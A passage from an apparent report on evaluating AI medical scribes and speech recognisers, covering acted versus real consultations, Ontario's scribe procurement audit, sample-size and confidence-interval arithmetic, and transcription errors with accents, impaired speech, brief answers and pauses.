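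Real patients also wander off the subject. Yim and colleagues compared 20 of their acted or written visits with 163 real family-medicine visits. About 34% of the sentences in the real transcripts matched something in the note, compared with 49% in the acted or written ones. A real patient may bring up a new symptom while talking about the hospital car park or a sister's divorce, details there would be no reason to include on a case card.

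Some features of acted recordings may make them harder to transcribe than real ones. In SIMSAMU, for example, callers' voices passed through a telephone and then a loudspeaker, unlike those on an actual emergency line. No fixed correction, such as adding five percentage points, can therefore convert the error rate on acted speech into the rate on real speech.

### Error rates on real and acted speech

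The ideal study would run one recogniser on real consultations and on acted versions of them, but such a study is hard to find. Ellis and colleagues used real calls and PriMock57, with a different recogniser for each. The alternative is to compare error rates from separate studies, which takes some care.

*Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024) gives rates on real visits for a recogniser designed for medical conversations. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested six recognisers on acted consultations: PriMock57, 109 of the Fareez interviews and 25 consultations acted by Nigerian medical professionals. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) introduces a collection of 240 practice consultations by 99 French medical students.

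| Speech | Published | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Google's test set | 2017 | 18.3% and 20.1% (two models) | Chiu and colleagues |
| Real, private test set | 2024 | Doctors 31.4%, patients 47.3% | *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* |
| Acted, PriMock57 | 2022 | 30.9% to 48.9% (six recognisers) | Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues |
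| Acted, PriMock57 | 2025 | Average 13.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.3% | Adedeji and colleagues |
| Acted, Fareez | 2025 | Average 8.7%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.2% | Adedeji and colleagues |
| Acted, Nigerian | 2025 | Average 17.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 10.2% | Adedeji and colleagues |
| Acted, PriMock57, doctors only | 2026 | 19.1% to 42.8% (small models) | Behling |
| Acted, French | 2026 | 7.7% (26 consultations) | *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* |

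Google did better on real patients in 2017 than any product did on PriMock57's acted consultations in 2022, but this does not show that acted speech is harder. Google had trained its models on 76,000 conversations of the same kind as the test. It also left out every turn shorter than five words, which removed answers like "no" and "not any more". The PriMock57 team kept short turns and averaged the error rates of individual utterances, so a wrong "yeah" counted as much as a completely wrong sentence.

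The 2024 figures for real visits are far worse than the 2025 figures for acted ones. In the real visits, 27.1% of the patients' words were missing from the transcript. Some of the gap is probably because real speech is harder to recognise, but the recognisers, the recordings and perhaps the scoring rules also differed.

Error rates also vary widely between acted collections. In the 2025 comparison, the average error rate on medical terms was 4.5% for the Fareez interviews, 10.1% for PriMock57 and 23.8% for the Nigerian consultations. A supplier could use results from any of these collections to advertise its accuracy "on medical conversations".

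The low French figure may understate the errors, because the annotators made the reference by correcting the recogniser's own transcript. People who work this way can easily miss a plausible mistake, which then counts as correct.

### Dictation as a substitute

Real dictation is easier to obtain than real conversation, but it is a poor substitute. MedASR, the dictation recogniser that did badly on Behling's mock consultations, did best of the four systems on a set of accented English recordings with many more medical terms. Its WER there was 17.9%, against 23.0% for the small version of Whisper. A hospital choosing a consultation scribe by testing only on those recordings would have picked the wrong product.

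*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, reports word error rates of 7.4% for general dictation and about 25% in mental health settings. It also lists 71% for emergency department notes and 97% to 98% for nursing records. Those last figures are so high that they probably measure something other than word error rate, such as the share of notes with at least one error or the share of words transcribed correctly.

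Even dictation can give much worse results than acted conversations. Appen's *MedTerm-90* (2026) tested seven commercial products on 1,413 real dictations totaling 90.5 hours. The best product captured 83.4% of the clinical terms and the worst 66.7%. All seven transcribed "hyponatremia" (too little sodium in the blood) as "hypernatremia" (too much).

Each recording had one speaker close to a microphone, which should have made transcription easier. But 70% of the recordings came over telephone dictation lines. Appen also paired the recordings with notes written by human scribes, who may have changed some of the terms counted as missed. Appen sells recordings like these, so it benefits from showing that products transcribe them poorly.

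### Ten conversations turned into 1,270 recordings

Synthetic audio can be made without actors. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) wanted to transcribe the meetings where a hospital team decides how to treat patients with breast cancer. A language model wrote ten meeting scripts from a consultant's template, and an oncologist checked that they were plausible. Amazon's text-to-speech software then turned them into audio, with a different voice and accent for each role.

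The researchers altered each recording in 127 ways, using combinations of background noise, echo, overlapping speech, changes in speed and pitch, and brief dropouts. This produced 1,270 recordings. Because the software had read from a script, they already had a reference transcript for each one.

The 1,270 recordings contain only ten conversations, so they are not independent tests. If one script mentions a drug that the recogniser can't handle, the recogniser may get the name wrong in all 127 versions. The resulting 10% failure rate would reflect only one failure in ten scripts, despite the large number of recordings. Another thousand variants would add no new drugs, voices or phrases.

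A standard correction shows how much this matters. If r is the correlation between results for variants of the same script, the recordings are worth about

1,270 / (1 + 126r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, that is about 20. With r at 1, when every variant of a script gives the same result, it is ten.

The variants are better suited to the narrower question of how each kind of distortion affects the transcript. The words stay the same, so any extra errors must come from the change in sound. The recognisers performed fairly well with background noise and altered pitch. The worst results came mostly from combinations of overlapping speech, changed speed and echo. *Beyond WER* uses the same kind of paired comparison to test AI scribes in noise.

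Dhiman and colleagues also used the synthetic recordings to tune Whisper, trying 100 combinations of settings and keeping those with the fewest word errors. This lowered its WER on the variants from 39% to 36%. The 36% figure makes the system look better than it is, because they tuned and scored it on the same recordings.

The researchers had kept back two recordings in which members of the real hospital team re-enacted discussions of past cases. On these, the tuned system's WER was 49% and 21%, so the synthetic result had underestimated the error rate for one meeting and overestimated it for the other. Tuning was aimed at word errors and reduced the WER on both human recordings, but the system captured fewer of the clinical terms that decide a patient's treatment. The share captured fell from 31% to 28% on the first recording and from 63% to 58% on the second.

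Synthetic tests can also reproduce their designers' assumptions. *TriageSim* (2026) generated 814 conversations between nurses and emergency patients, and reports error rates of 5.7% for nurses' speech and 16.0% for patients' speech. The designers gave the patients more hesitations and more varied accents, so the gap partly reflects those choices.

A synthetic test may rank products in the wrong order. In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 223 nurse dictations, then tested how well language models extracted the clinical observations from the text. GPT-4o scored 88.3 on a combined accuracy measure, against 86.7 for the newer GPT-4.1. On 149 real dictations from three hospitals, GPT-4.1 scored higher, at 88.5 against 86.8. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had an advantage on text it had written.

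Speech recognisers could gain a similar advantage. Liu and Liu (2026) propose generating doctor-patient conversations, with audio, to teach recognisers medical terms. This is a sensible way to deal with rare drug names, but a recogniser trained on one program's artificial voices may do unusually well on a test that uses those voices.

### The same few recordings

Much of this research uses PriMock57, including the work of Ellis and colleagues, Behling, and both studies led by Adedeji. Corbeil and colleagues built a test of medical orders from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. Singh and colleagues tested voice disguise on 390 conversations, which combined PriMock57, the Fareez interviews and SIMSAMU.

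Sharing a test makes results easier to compare, but agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they all depend on the same seven clinicians and 57 actors, most of them aged 25 to 45. If one clinician speaks very clearly, that affects every study. Only three consultations are about mental health, and only two are about asthma.

Companies can also train recognisers on recordings that anyone can download. Fareez and colleagues offer their collection for training language-processing models as well as for testing transcription. A recogniser trained on a recording and its transcript may do better on that recording than on new speech. Outsiders usually can't check whether a test recording was used in training, because many suppliers don't disclose what they trained on. There is no direct evidence that this has inflated the scores above, but it is hard to rule out.

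Microsoft's Azure recogniser had a WER of 31.3% on PriMock57 in the 2022 study and 18.4% in the 2025 one. Better software probably explains most of the improvement, but the two teams also scored transcripts differently. By 2025 the recordings had also been public for about three years, so they could have been used to train the recogniser. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement each factor explains.

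New recordings avoid the problem at first. Appen used only audio that none of the tested companies had bought. A hospital could record a dozen acted consultations of its own, using cards like PriMock57's, and be suspicious of any product that does much worse on them than on the public set. It should also get the supplier to agree not to keep the audio, because the recordings are no longer secret once the supplier has a copy.

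### Why simulated tests are still worth running

Despite these faults, simulation lets the tester know exactly what was said, which real recordings can't do. Chiu and colleagues found that human transcribers often filled in short words whether or not they were audible, so that "had blood work" became "I had blood work". A recogniser that leaves out the "I" is then marked wrong for omitting a word that may not be in the recording. With a script, the tester only has to check that the actors kept to it. The script also shows who said each line. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, used simulated conversations to study both wrongly transcribed words and words assigned to the wrong speaker.

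Testers can also script the details that matter most for safety. If clobazam comes up in one consultation in a thousand, a hospital would need about 50,000 real consultations to collect 50 mentions, but 50 volunteers could each say it once in an afternoon. The same script can include a penicillin allergy, a dose of 15 mg that could be misheard as 50, and a relative who answers for the patient. The tester can then record it again with the microphone across the room and check which details are still transcribed correctly.

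Other people can also repeat work done on acted consultations. Ellis and colleagues published their clinicians' grades for the PriMock57 errors, so anyone can dispute them line by line. The team couldn't share the data from the real telephone calls.

A simulated test is most useful for rejecting a product. If a scribe writes "clonazepam" when a healthy actor says "clobazam" clearly into a nearby microphone, it is unlikely to do better with a breathless patient on the far side of the room. Passing is much weaker evidence of how the product will perform with real patients. Because the recordings stay the same, rerunning the test is also an inexpensive way to check whether a supplier's update has broken something that used to work.

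Testing on acted and synthetic consultations can't establish how often serious errors will happen in a particular service. The scriptwriters decide how often difficult words come up, and the patients who are hardest to transcribe don't take part.

A hospital could learn more by running the same product on 50 acted consultations and 50 of its own real ones. The comparison would be rough with so few recordings. But if serious errors were about three times as common with real patients, the hospital would know not to rely on a good score on the acted set alone when the next update arrived.

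## Working out what a small test can show

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested the AI scribes it was buying for Ontario's doctors on just two recordings of simulated consultations, the same two for every bidder. Clinicians from two provincial health organisations checked the resulting notes. In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario reported that all 20 approved products made errors. Nine invented content, twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

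These results are alarming, but two recordings show very little about any one product. A hospital can use fairly simple arithmetic to work out in advance how much a test of a given size could show.

### How Ontario chose its scribes

Bidders needed 371 points out of 530. The accuracy of the notes was worth up to 20 points (4%), while a business presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 (30%). No criterion had a minimum mark at this stage, so a company could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still win approval.

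Supply Ontario didn't ask for a live demonstration either. The companies processed the recordings themselves, then sent in the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. They could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a scribe randomly gets a drug wrong half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one note with the right drug.

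Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy and security more weight in future purchases. It agreed to set minimum thresholds and said it would "consider" live demonstrations. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that the errors arose while officials were still reviewing the scribes, not "in operational use with doctors". CHCH, a local television station, reports that he also said doctors with scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, replied that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent visit.

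The minister is right that no doctor used the test notes to treat a patient. But the province approved the products that made these errors, and the time they save doesn't show whether they record the right drug. Doctors also had reason to trust the approval. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, two Ontario family doctors write that physicians "were assured" that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions.

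A better defence is that the results are old. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting where Spence presented the audit, notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. The products may well have improved since then, but a test of the old versions can't show whether they have.

### Luck in a two-recording test

Three of the 20 products captured the mental health details in both tests, so a doctor might reasonably prefer one of those three. Eleven others missed details in one test and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (57.5%) had this fault.

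Suppose that the products were all equally good, and that each had a 57.5% chance of missing something in any note. Luck alone would then give almost the same split:

| Mental health details missed in | Products in Ontario's test | Expected from 20 equally good products |
|---|---|---|
| Both notes | 6 | 6.6 |
| One note | 11 | 9.8 |
| Neither note | 3 | 3.6 |

The three clean products may really be better than the rest, but these results give no reason to think so.

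The drug errors are just as hard to interpret. If every product got a drug wrong in 37% of consultations, each would have a 40% chance of transcribing two recordings without a drug error, and about 12 of the 20 would make at least one. With ten recordings, the chance of avoiding a drug error would fall to 1%, so even a slightly larger test would have been much more useful.

The 40 notes are also not independent evidence, because they all came from the same two recordings. All twelve wrong drugs could have come from one name that an actor mumbled. Ontario's test was good evidence that serious errors were common on these recordings, and this should have prompted a larger test, but it could not show which scribe to buy.

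### How many clean consultations are enough?

Suppose a scribe makes no serious errors in n consultations. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because rare errors can easily fail to turn up in a small sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean consultations in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

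If the rate were any higher, the chance of a clean result would be less than one in twenty. Statisticians call the approximation the "rule of three", which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Consultations without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 (Ontario's test) | 78% |
| 57 (the size of PriMock57) | 5.1% |
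| 272 (the size of the Fareez collection) | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A hospital that allows one serious error per 1,000 notes therefore needs about 3,000 consultations without a serious error to show it meets that limit. If they averaged 7.6 minutes, as in Alberta's emergency departments, listening to them all would take 380 hours. A limit of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 consultations without a serious error, which is probably more than any single hospital could test.

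A supplier can make its bound look better by choosing a lower confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes software that estimates how many records match a description, uses 90%, which changes the rule to 2.3/n. After 1,000 clean consultations, the bound is 0.23% at 90% confidence and 0.30% at 95%. Either level is fine as long as the supplier says which it used.

Requiring a perfect result also fails many good products. A scribe with a true rate of one in 2,000 is twice as good as a limit of one in 1,000 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 consultations without an error. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the same claim. Here are the figures for an easier limit of 1%:

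| Serious errors allowed | Consultations needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a product with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The hospital has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 299 consultations, finds an error and then extends the test to 473, it gives a bad product a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

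All these bounds assume that the recordings are a random sample of the consultations that matter to the hospital. A clean result on PriMock57 would show a rate below 5.1% only for similar consultations, with healthy actors and nearby microphones.

They also assume that the reviewers notice every error. The most sensitive automated check that Fox and colleagues tried flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had an omission. If a check with that sensitivity found no omissions in 272 notes, the upper bound on the omission rate would be about 3.0%, not 1.1%.

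### Intervals when the test does find errors

Most tests find some errors, and their results need a confidence interval with both a lower and an upper limit. The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured error rate and n is the number of items tested. This works for large tests, but when a small test finds no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the true error rate were known to be zero.

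The Wilson interval, a slightly more complicated formula that most statistics software includes, doesn't have this problem. Arawjo (2026) ran simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* to find methods that work with fewer than 100 items, and recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results. In the invented report used earlier, 12 of 400 notes had serious errors, a rate of 3% with a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. A hospital with a limit of 4% couldn't tell from this test whether the product met it.

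Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests this small. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the test's own results to see how much the score varies. In his simulations, these intervals were almost always too narrow. Ellis and colleagues used a bootstrap for their LLM judge, which was right on 45 of 50 test cases, and got an interval of 82% to 96%. The Wilson interval is 79% to 96%. The bootstrap's lower limit is only three points higher, but it makes the judge look slightly more reliable than the evidence supports.

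Arawjo's software reports no statistics at all below 15 items. Ontario's test had two.

### Why 298 utterances count as about 185

A test's effective sample size can be smaller than its number of recordings. Ellis and colleagues' clinicians graded 298 utterances from only 42 calls and consultations. If a patient has a strong accent or a bad phone line, the recogniser may make errors in everything she says, so her second utterance adds less information than one from a new patient would.

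The correction is the same as for the 1,270 synthetic recordings. Dividing the number of utterances by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent utterances they are worth:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of utterances per conversation, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same conversation.

With 298 utterances from 42 conversations, m is about 7.1. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.61 and the effective sample size is about 185. The value of ρ is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

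| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 298 |
| 0.05 | 1.30 | 228 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 185 |
| 0.3 | 2.83 | 105 |
| 1 | 7.10 | 42 |

The audit by Fox and colleagues shows the effect in real data. Their review panel upheld 10.48% of candidate errors. Treating the 5,898 candidates as independent gives an interval of 9.72% to 11.29%. The researchers instead resampled whole consultations, which keeps related candidates together, and got 8.9% to 12.1%. That interval is about twice as wide, so the 5,898 candidates gave only about as much precision as 1,400 independent ones would. All 18 findings of an illness assigned to the wrong relative came from a single consultation.

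*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports even larger effects in tests of language models. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

Consultations can be clustered too, because several may share the same clinician or room. PriMock57 has 57 consultations but only seven clinicians, about eight consultations for each. If ρ is again 0.1, the 57 would be equivalent to about 33 independent consultations, and the upper bound after a clean test would rise from 5.1% to roughly 8.6%. Seven clinicians are also too few to estimate ρ with any confidence.

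Word error rate has the same problem on a larger scale. If a test's 80,000 words come from 57 conversations, the confidence interval should come from resampling conversations, because resampling words would make the result look more precise than it is. A hospital with a fixed budget for reviewing is therefore better off taking a few minutes from each of many patients than an hour from each of a few.

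### Telling two products apart

Suppose one scribe makes serious errors in 10% of consultations and another in 15%. If each product gets its own set of recordings, the number needed per product is about

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. With 10% and 15% the answer is 683, or about 685 with a slightly more careful version of the formula. The hospital would need about 1,370 recordings in total. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this calculation, including for products tested on the same items.

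Using the same recordings for both products halves the total at once. It usually helps further, because a consultation that is hard for one product tends to be hard for the other. Suppose 100 recordings give these results:

| | Product B right | Product B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Product A right** | 83 | 7 |
| **Product A wrong** | 2 | 8 |

Product A is wrong in 10 of the 100 recordings and product B in 15. Only the nine recordings where one product is right and the other wrong help show which is better, and B is wrong in seven of those and A in two. Two equally good products would give a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so 100 recordings aren't enough to tell which is better. If the same pattern continued, about 280 would be. McNemar's test does this calculation, and Arawjo recommends a version of it called mid-p for small tests.

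The reduction in recordings depends on how often the products fail on the same ones. If their errors were unrelated, the hospital would need nearly 690 shared recordings. Miller calls pairing a "free" gain in precision because it requires nothing extra when the same test items are available anyway. But pairing only works with products that accept recorded audio, and it shows only which product is better, so both could still be too unreliable to use.

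Every company in Ontario's test got the same recordings, so the test was paired. The 20 products make 190 pairs. If all the products were equally good and the province tested every pair at the usual 5% level, it should expect nine or ten "significant" differences from luck alone. *evalci* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. A buyer could also use a first round to choose two or three finalists, then compare those on new recordings. The recordings should be new because the winner of a first round has usually been a bit lucky, so its score tends to fall when it is tested again.

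### Small groups become tiny

A test that is large enough overall can still be too small for a particular group of patients. If 5% of patients have a speech impairment, a random sample of 57 would contain about three of them and would have a 5% chance of containing none. If the scribe made no errors with those three, the upper bound on its error rate for the group would be 63%.

To bring the bound for this group below 5%, a test must include 59 of its members and find no errors. A random sample would need about 1,180 patients to include that many. Groups defined by two characteristics are even smaller. If a fifth of the patients with speech impairments also need an interpreter, they make up 1% of all patients, and a sample of 57 will probably include none of them.

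The same Ontario audit also covers the province's plan to check people's identities online by matching their faces. The supplier reported that its test group of 214 people was "too small" and not diverse enough. A group that made up five percent of that test would have about eleven people. For the scribes, Supply Ontario asked companies to describe how they controlled bias but didn't ask for test results. It has agreed to require them in future, and it should ask for the number of people in each group as well as the error rates.

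The only real solution is to deliberately recruit more people from the groups that matter rather than rely on a random sample to include them. When that isn't possible, the hospital should report the counts ("no errors in three patients") without a percentage, because "0% errors" sounds reassuring even with so few patients.

### Getting more from the same number of recordings

A hospital can learn more about dangerous errors by testing more of the consultations where they are likely. Suppose 10% of consultations include a new prescription, and the hospital can review 300 consultations. A random sample would contain about 30 with a new prescription. The hospital could instead choose 150 with a new prescription and 150 without, then weight the results to reflect the actual proportions.

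Say it finds serious errors in 12 of the 150 with a prescription (8%) and in one of the other 150 (0.7%). The raw rate is 13 in 300, or 4.3%, which is much too high because the sample has too many prescriptions. The weighted rate is

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.7% = 1.4%

The hospital gets a far better estimate for prescriptions but not a much better one for consultations overall. The single error in the ordinary group counts nine times as much as each of the other errors, and one more or one fewer error in that group would change the overall rate by 0.6 percentage points. The hospital also has to choose the consultations from its prescribing records, because a search of the scribe's notes for drug names would miss every consultation where the scribe had left the drug out.

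Sequential testing saves effort by checking results as they arrive. Testers can safely reject a product as soon as it has made more errors than the plan allows, because further recordings couldn't change the decision. Bad products fail quickly this way. One that gets a drug wrong in 30% of consultations has a 97% chance of making at least one such error in the first ten.

Stopping early to accept a product is riskier. A tester who checks the results after every recording and stops when they look good will approve too many products, and so will one who allows retakes. A product with a true error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of completing 59 consultations without an error, but if its supplier can take the test five times, it has a 22% chance of passing at least once.

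*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. The bound is valid whenever the tester stops, so the tester can check the results repeatedly along the way. This is useful for testing a scribe, since a hospital can write a checklist only for errors it has thought of. A common rough estimate of the chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of consultations tested. If six kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 200 consultations, the chance that the next consultation brings a new kind is about 3%. Because the tester can stop at any time, the bound is wider than a test of fixed size would give. A supplier's update in the middle of the test also makes the result unreliable, because the early and late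 consultations then test different products.

Hospitals can also pool their results, but consultations at the same hospital are clustered because they share microphones, rooms and local accents. If five hospitals each had 200 clean consultations, even a ρ as low as 0.01 would give a design effect of about 3. The 1,000 consultations would then count as about 330 independent ones, and the bound would be 0.9%, compared with 0.3% without clustering.

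Pooling can also hide a bad site. If four hospitals have an error rate of 1% and the fifth has 10%, the average is 2.8%, which describes none of them. A pooled rate also depends on how much each source contributes. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across four sources of consultations. The overall figure was 31.3%, but it would have been 25.9% if each source had counted equally.

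Pooling also avoids repeated work. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, Canada Health Infoway's national programme used one advisory group to set requirements and take part in vendor testing and live demonstrations for all the regions that joined. A shared test can include far more than two recordings, though each region should still run a small check with its own patients.

Clinicians' time is often scarcer than recordings, and an LLM judge can make it go further. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which the judge scores everything, clinicians score a random sample, and the difference between their scores on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of 1,000 notes. Clinicians check a random 100 of them and find errors in 11, where the judge had found errors in seven. The judge's rate was four percentage points too low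 on this sample, so the simplest form of the method adds four points to the 8%, giving a corrected rate of 12%.

The more closely the judge's scores follow the clinicians', the more time this saves. Arawjo calculates that when the squared correlation between them is 0.4, each clinician's label is worth about one and a half. Below 0.2, he considers the judge too poor to use. Judges are bad at noticing omissions, so they will probably save little time there. He also warns against skipping the correction even when the judge and the humans agree well. On a five-point scale, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

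### Planning a test

A hospital can plan its test in an afternoon, before it asks anyone for a recording:

1. **Write down the error and the limit.** For example, the draft note should name a wrong drug in fewer than 1% of consultations.
2. **Choose the consultations.** Draw them at random from the appointment list, including the noisy and awkward ones. If some types are more dangerous, take extra and record how common each type is so that someone can weight the results.
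3. **Find the number needed.** For a limit of 1%, this is 299 with no errors allowed or 628 with two. To compare products, run them all on the same recordings and use a small pilot to see how often they disagree.
4. **Allow for clustering.** If each clinician contributes about ten consultations and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is about 1.2, so 628 becomes about 750. The extra consultations should come from more clinicians, not more from the same ones.
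5. **Count each group that matters.** Multiply the total by the group's share of patients. If the answer is three, recruit more people from that group or accept that the test won't cover them.
6. **Fix the rules before anyone sees a result.** These include who reviews the notes, when the test stops, whether a supplier may try again, and how to count a recording that the product fails to process. Leaving such failures out would flatter a product that breaks down on difficult audio. Hospital staff should run the software themselves, once per recording unless the plan says otherwise.
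7. **If the number is too large, weaken the claim.** A hospital that can afford only 100 recordings can show an error rate below 3% at best. It can decide that 3% is acceptable for a limited trial in which a second person checks every draft against the recording, and use those checks to collect the rest of the evidence.

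## Testing with the speakers and places found in care

A random sample of consultations gives a fair average, but the average can hide the patients a scribe serves worst. Suppose a scribe makes serious errors in 1% of consultations with most patients, but in 15% with the one patient in twenty whose speech is slurred after a stroke. The overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7%

A hospital with a 2% limit on errors would approve this scribe, even though the scribe's error rate for stroke patients is more than seven times that limit.

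Patients whose speech is hard to transcribe are often also at greater risk from transcription errors. If a recogniser gets each drug name right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name is 4% for a patient who lists two drugs and 22% for one who lists twelve. People on twelve drugs tend to be old and ill, and the public test collections, whose actors are mostly young, leave them out.

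### Accents

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tried to isolate the effect of accent. They had speech software read the scripts of five mock GP consultations in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents. In each recording, either the patient or the doctor had the accent, and the other speaker had a neutral synthetic voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also read the patient's part. One scribe wrote notes from the 70 recordings, and the researchers counted the omissions, inaccuracies and invented statements.

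Neither the patient's accent (p = 0.851) nor the doctor's (p = 0.98) made a statistically significant difference to the number of errors. Most errors were omissions, which were slightly more common when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent.

This offers only limited reassurance, because each accent had about five recordings per role, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The researchers also chose synthetic voices that were easy to understand, and every speaker used the same words, whereas people who speak a dialect often use different grammar too. The transcripts did contain accent errors, including lost final sounds that affected negation, as when "can't" becomes "can". The language model may have corrected some of these from context and left out other details it couldn't interpret.

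The same study tested whether a patient's personality affected the scribe's errors. Actors played four scenarios in each of five personality styles, and the scribe made a median of 3.5 errors with extraverted patients and 1.5 with conscientious ones. With four consultations per style, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Adedeji and colleagues found much larger gaps between their Nigerian, British and North American recordings, but the recordings also differ in topics, equipment and actors, so accent may not explain the whole gap. Patients' speech was harder to transcribe than doctors' in all three collections. Soniox, a commercial recogniser, had an error rate of 24.7% on the Nigerian patients' speech and 13.5% on the doctors', counting words assigned to the wrong speaker as errors. Nigerian medical professionals played both roles, so accent is unlikely to explain that difference.

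The researchers also asked language models to correct the transcripts, which improved those from weak recognisers but could make those from good ones worse. On the Nigerian recordings, correction by Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the WER of Microsoft Azure's transcripts from 27.4% to 23.9%, but raised that of Gemini's own from 10.2% to 12.9%. With a third recogniser, correction removed 44 wrong substitutions in drug names and added 12 drug names that didn't belong. A supplier that offers such correction to deal with accents should report how many words it adds.

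### Impaired speech

"Speech impairment" is too broad a category for a test, because a recogniser could transcribe one kind accurately and fail on another. Dysarthria, which often follows a stroke or comes with Parkinson's disease, slurs speech because the muscles are weak or badly controlled. Aphasia, another common result of a stroke, affects language, so a person may pronounce words clearly but take long pauses to find them or choose the wrong ones.

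Draper and colleagues found differences of this kind when they ran public recordings of five speech disorders through the scribe's recogniser. It transcribed speakers with a cleft palate almost perfectly but did much worse with phonological impairment, where a speaker drops or swaps whole classes of sounds (saying "tat" for "cat", for example). It also made substantial errors with articulation disorders. An average over the five disorders would not have shown these differences.

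The recordings weren't medical, so the researchers scored only the transcripts. The five disorders did not include dysarthria or aphasia, which are more likely to be found in a stroke ward or nursing home. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review, concludes from earlier studies that general-purpose recognisers need dedicated adaptation to work reliably for people with atypical speech. A hospital that treats many such patients should therefore assume that a general-purpose scribe will do badly with them until a test shows otherwise.

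### When "mm-hm" is the answer

Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *“Mm-hm,” “Uh-uh”*, tested whether speech recognisers pick up answers like the "mm-hm" a patient might give when a doctor asks if she is allergic to penicillin. Two graduate students in a sound studio read aloud the transcripts of 36 real primary care visits in Michigan. The 135,647 words included 3,284 sounds such as "um", "oh" and "mm-hm". Only 76 of these carried clinical information, and patients had made 75 of them.

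| Error rate | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Common sounds such as "um" and "mm-hm" | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| The 76 sounds with clinical information | 94.7% | 98.7% |

Both products were versions designed for medical conversations. Getting all 76 sounds wrong would add only about 0.06 percentage points to the word error rate, because they are such a small part of the total.

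The recogniser usually left the sound out or wrote something ambiguous, such as "hum" for "mm-hm", but it never changed a yes to a no. The transcript then contains a question about penicillin with no clear reply, and the language model may leave the allergy out of the note or treat the lack of a clear reply as a no.

The researchers ran this test in November 2021, so current products may do better. But the conditions were easier than in a clinic, with two native speakers close to a good microphone. Suppliers' figures may not cover these short replies. Google's early test on real visits, for instance, left out every turn shorter than five words.

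A hospital can check a current product in an afternoon by having volunteers answer 50 scripted questions with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh". Clinicians can also avoid relying on these sounds by repeating the answer aloud ("so you are allergic to penicillin"), which gives the recogniser a full sentence to transcribe.

### Text invented in pauses

Pauses can cause the opposite error, in which the recogniser writes words that nobody said. Silence gives Whisper's decoder almost no information, so it predicts the next word mostly from the words it has already written. If a patient says "I went to the" and then spends six seconds looking for the next word, the decoder may finish the sentence. It then uses the invented words to predict the next ones, so a single wrong guess can grow into a whole sentence. Whisper can mark audio as containing no speech, but it doesn't always do so when nobody is speaking, especially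 if there is breathing or a distant television.

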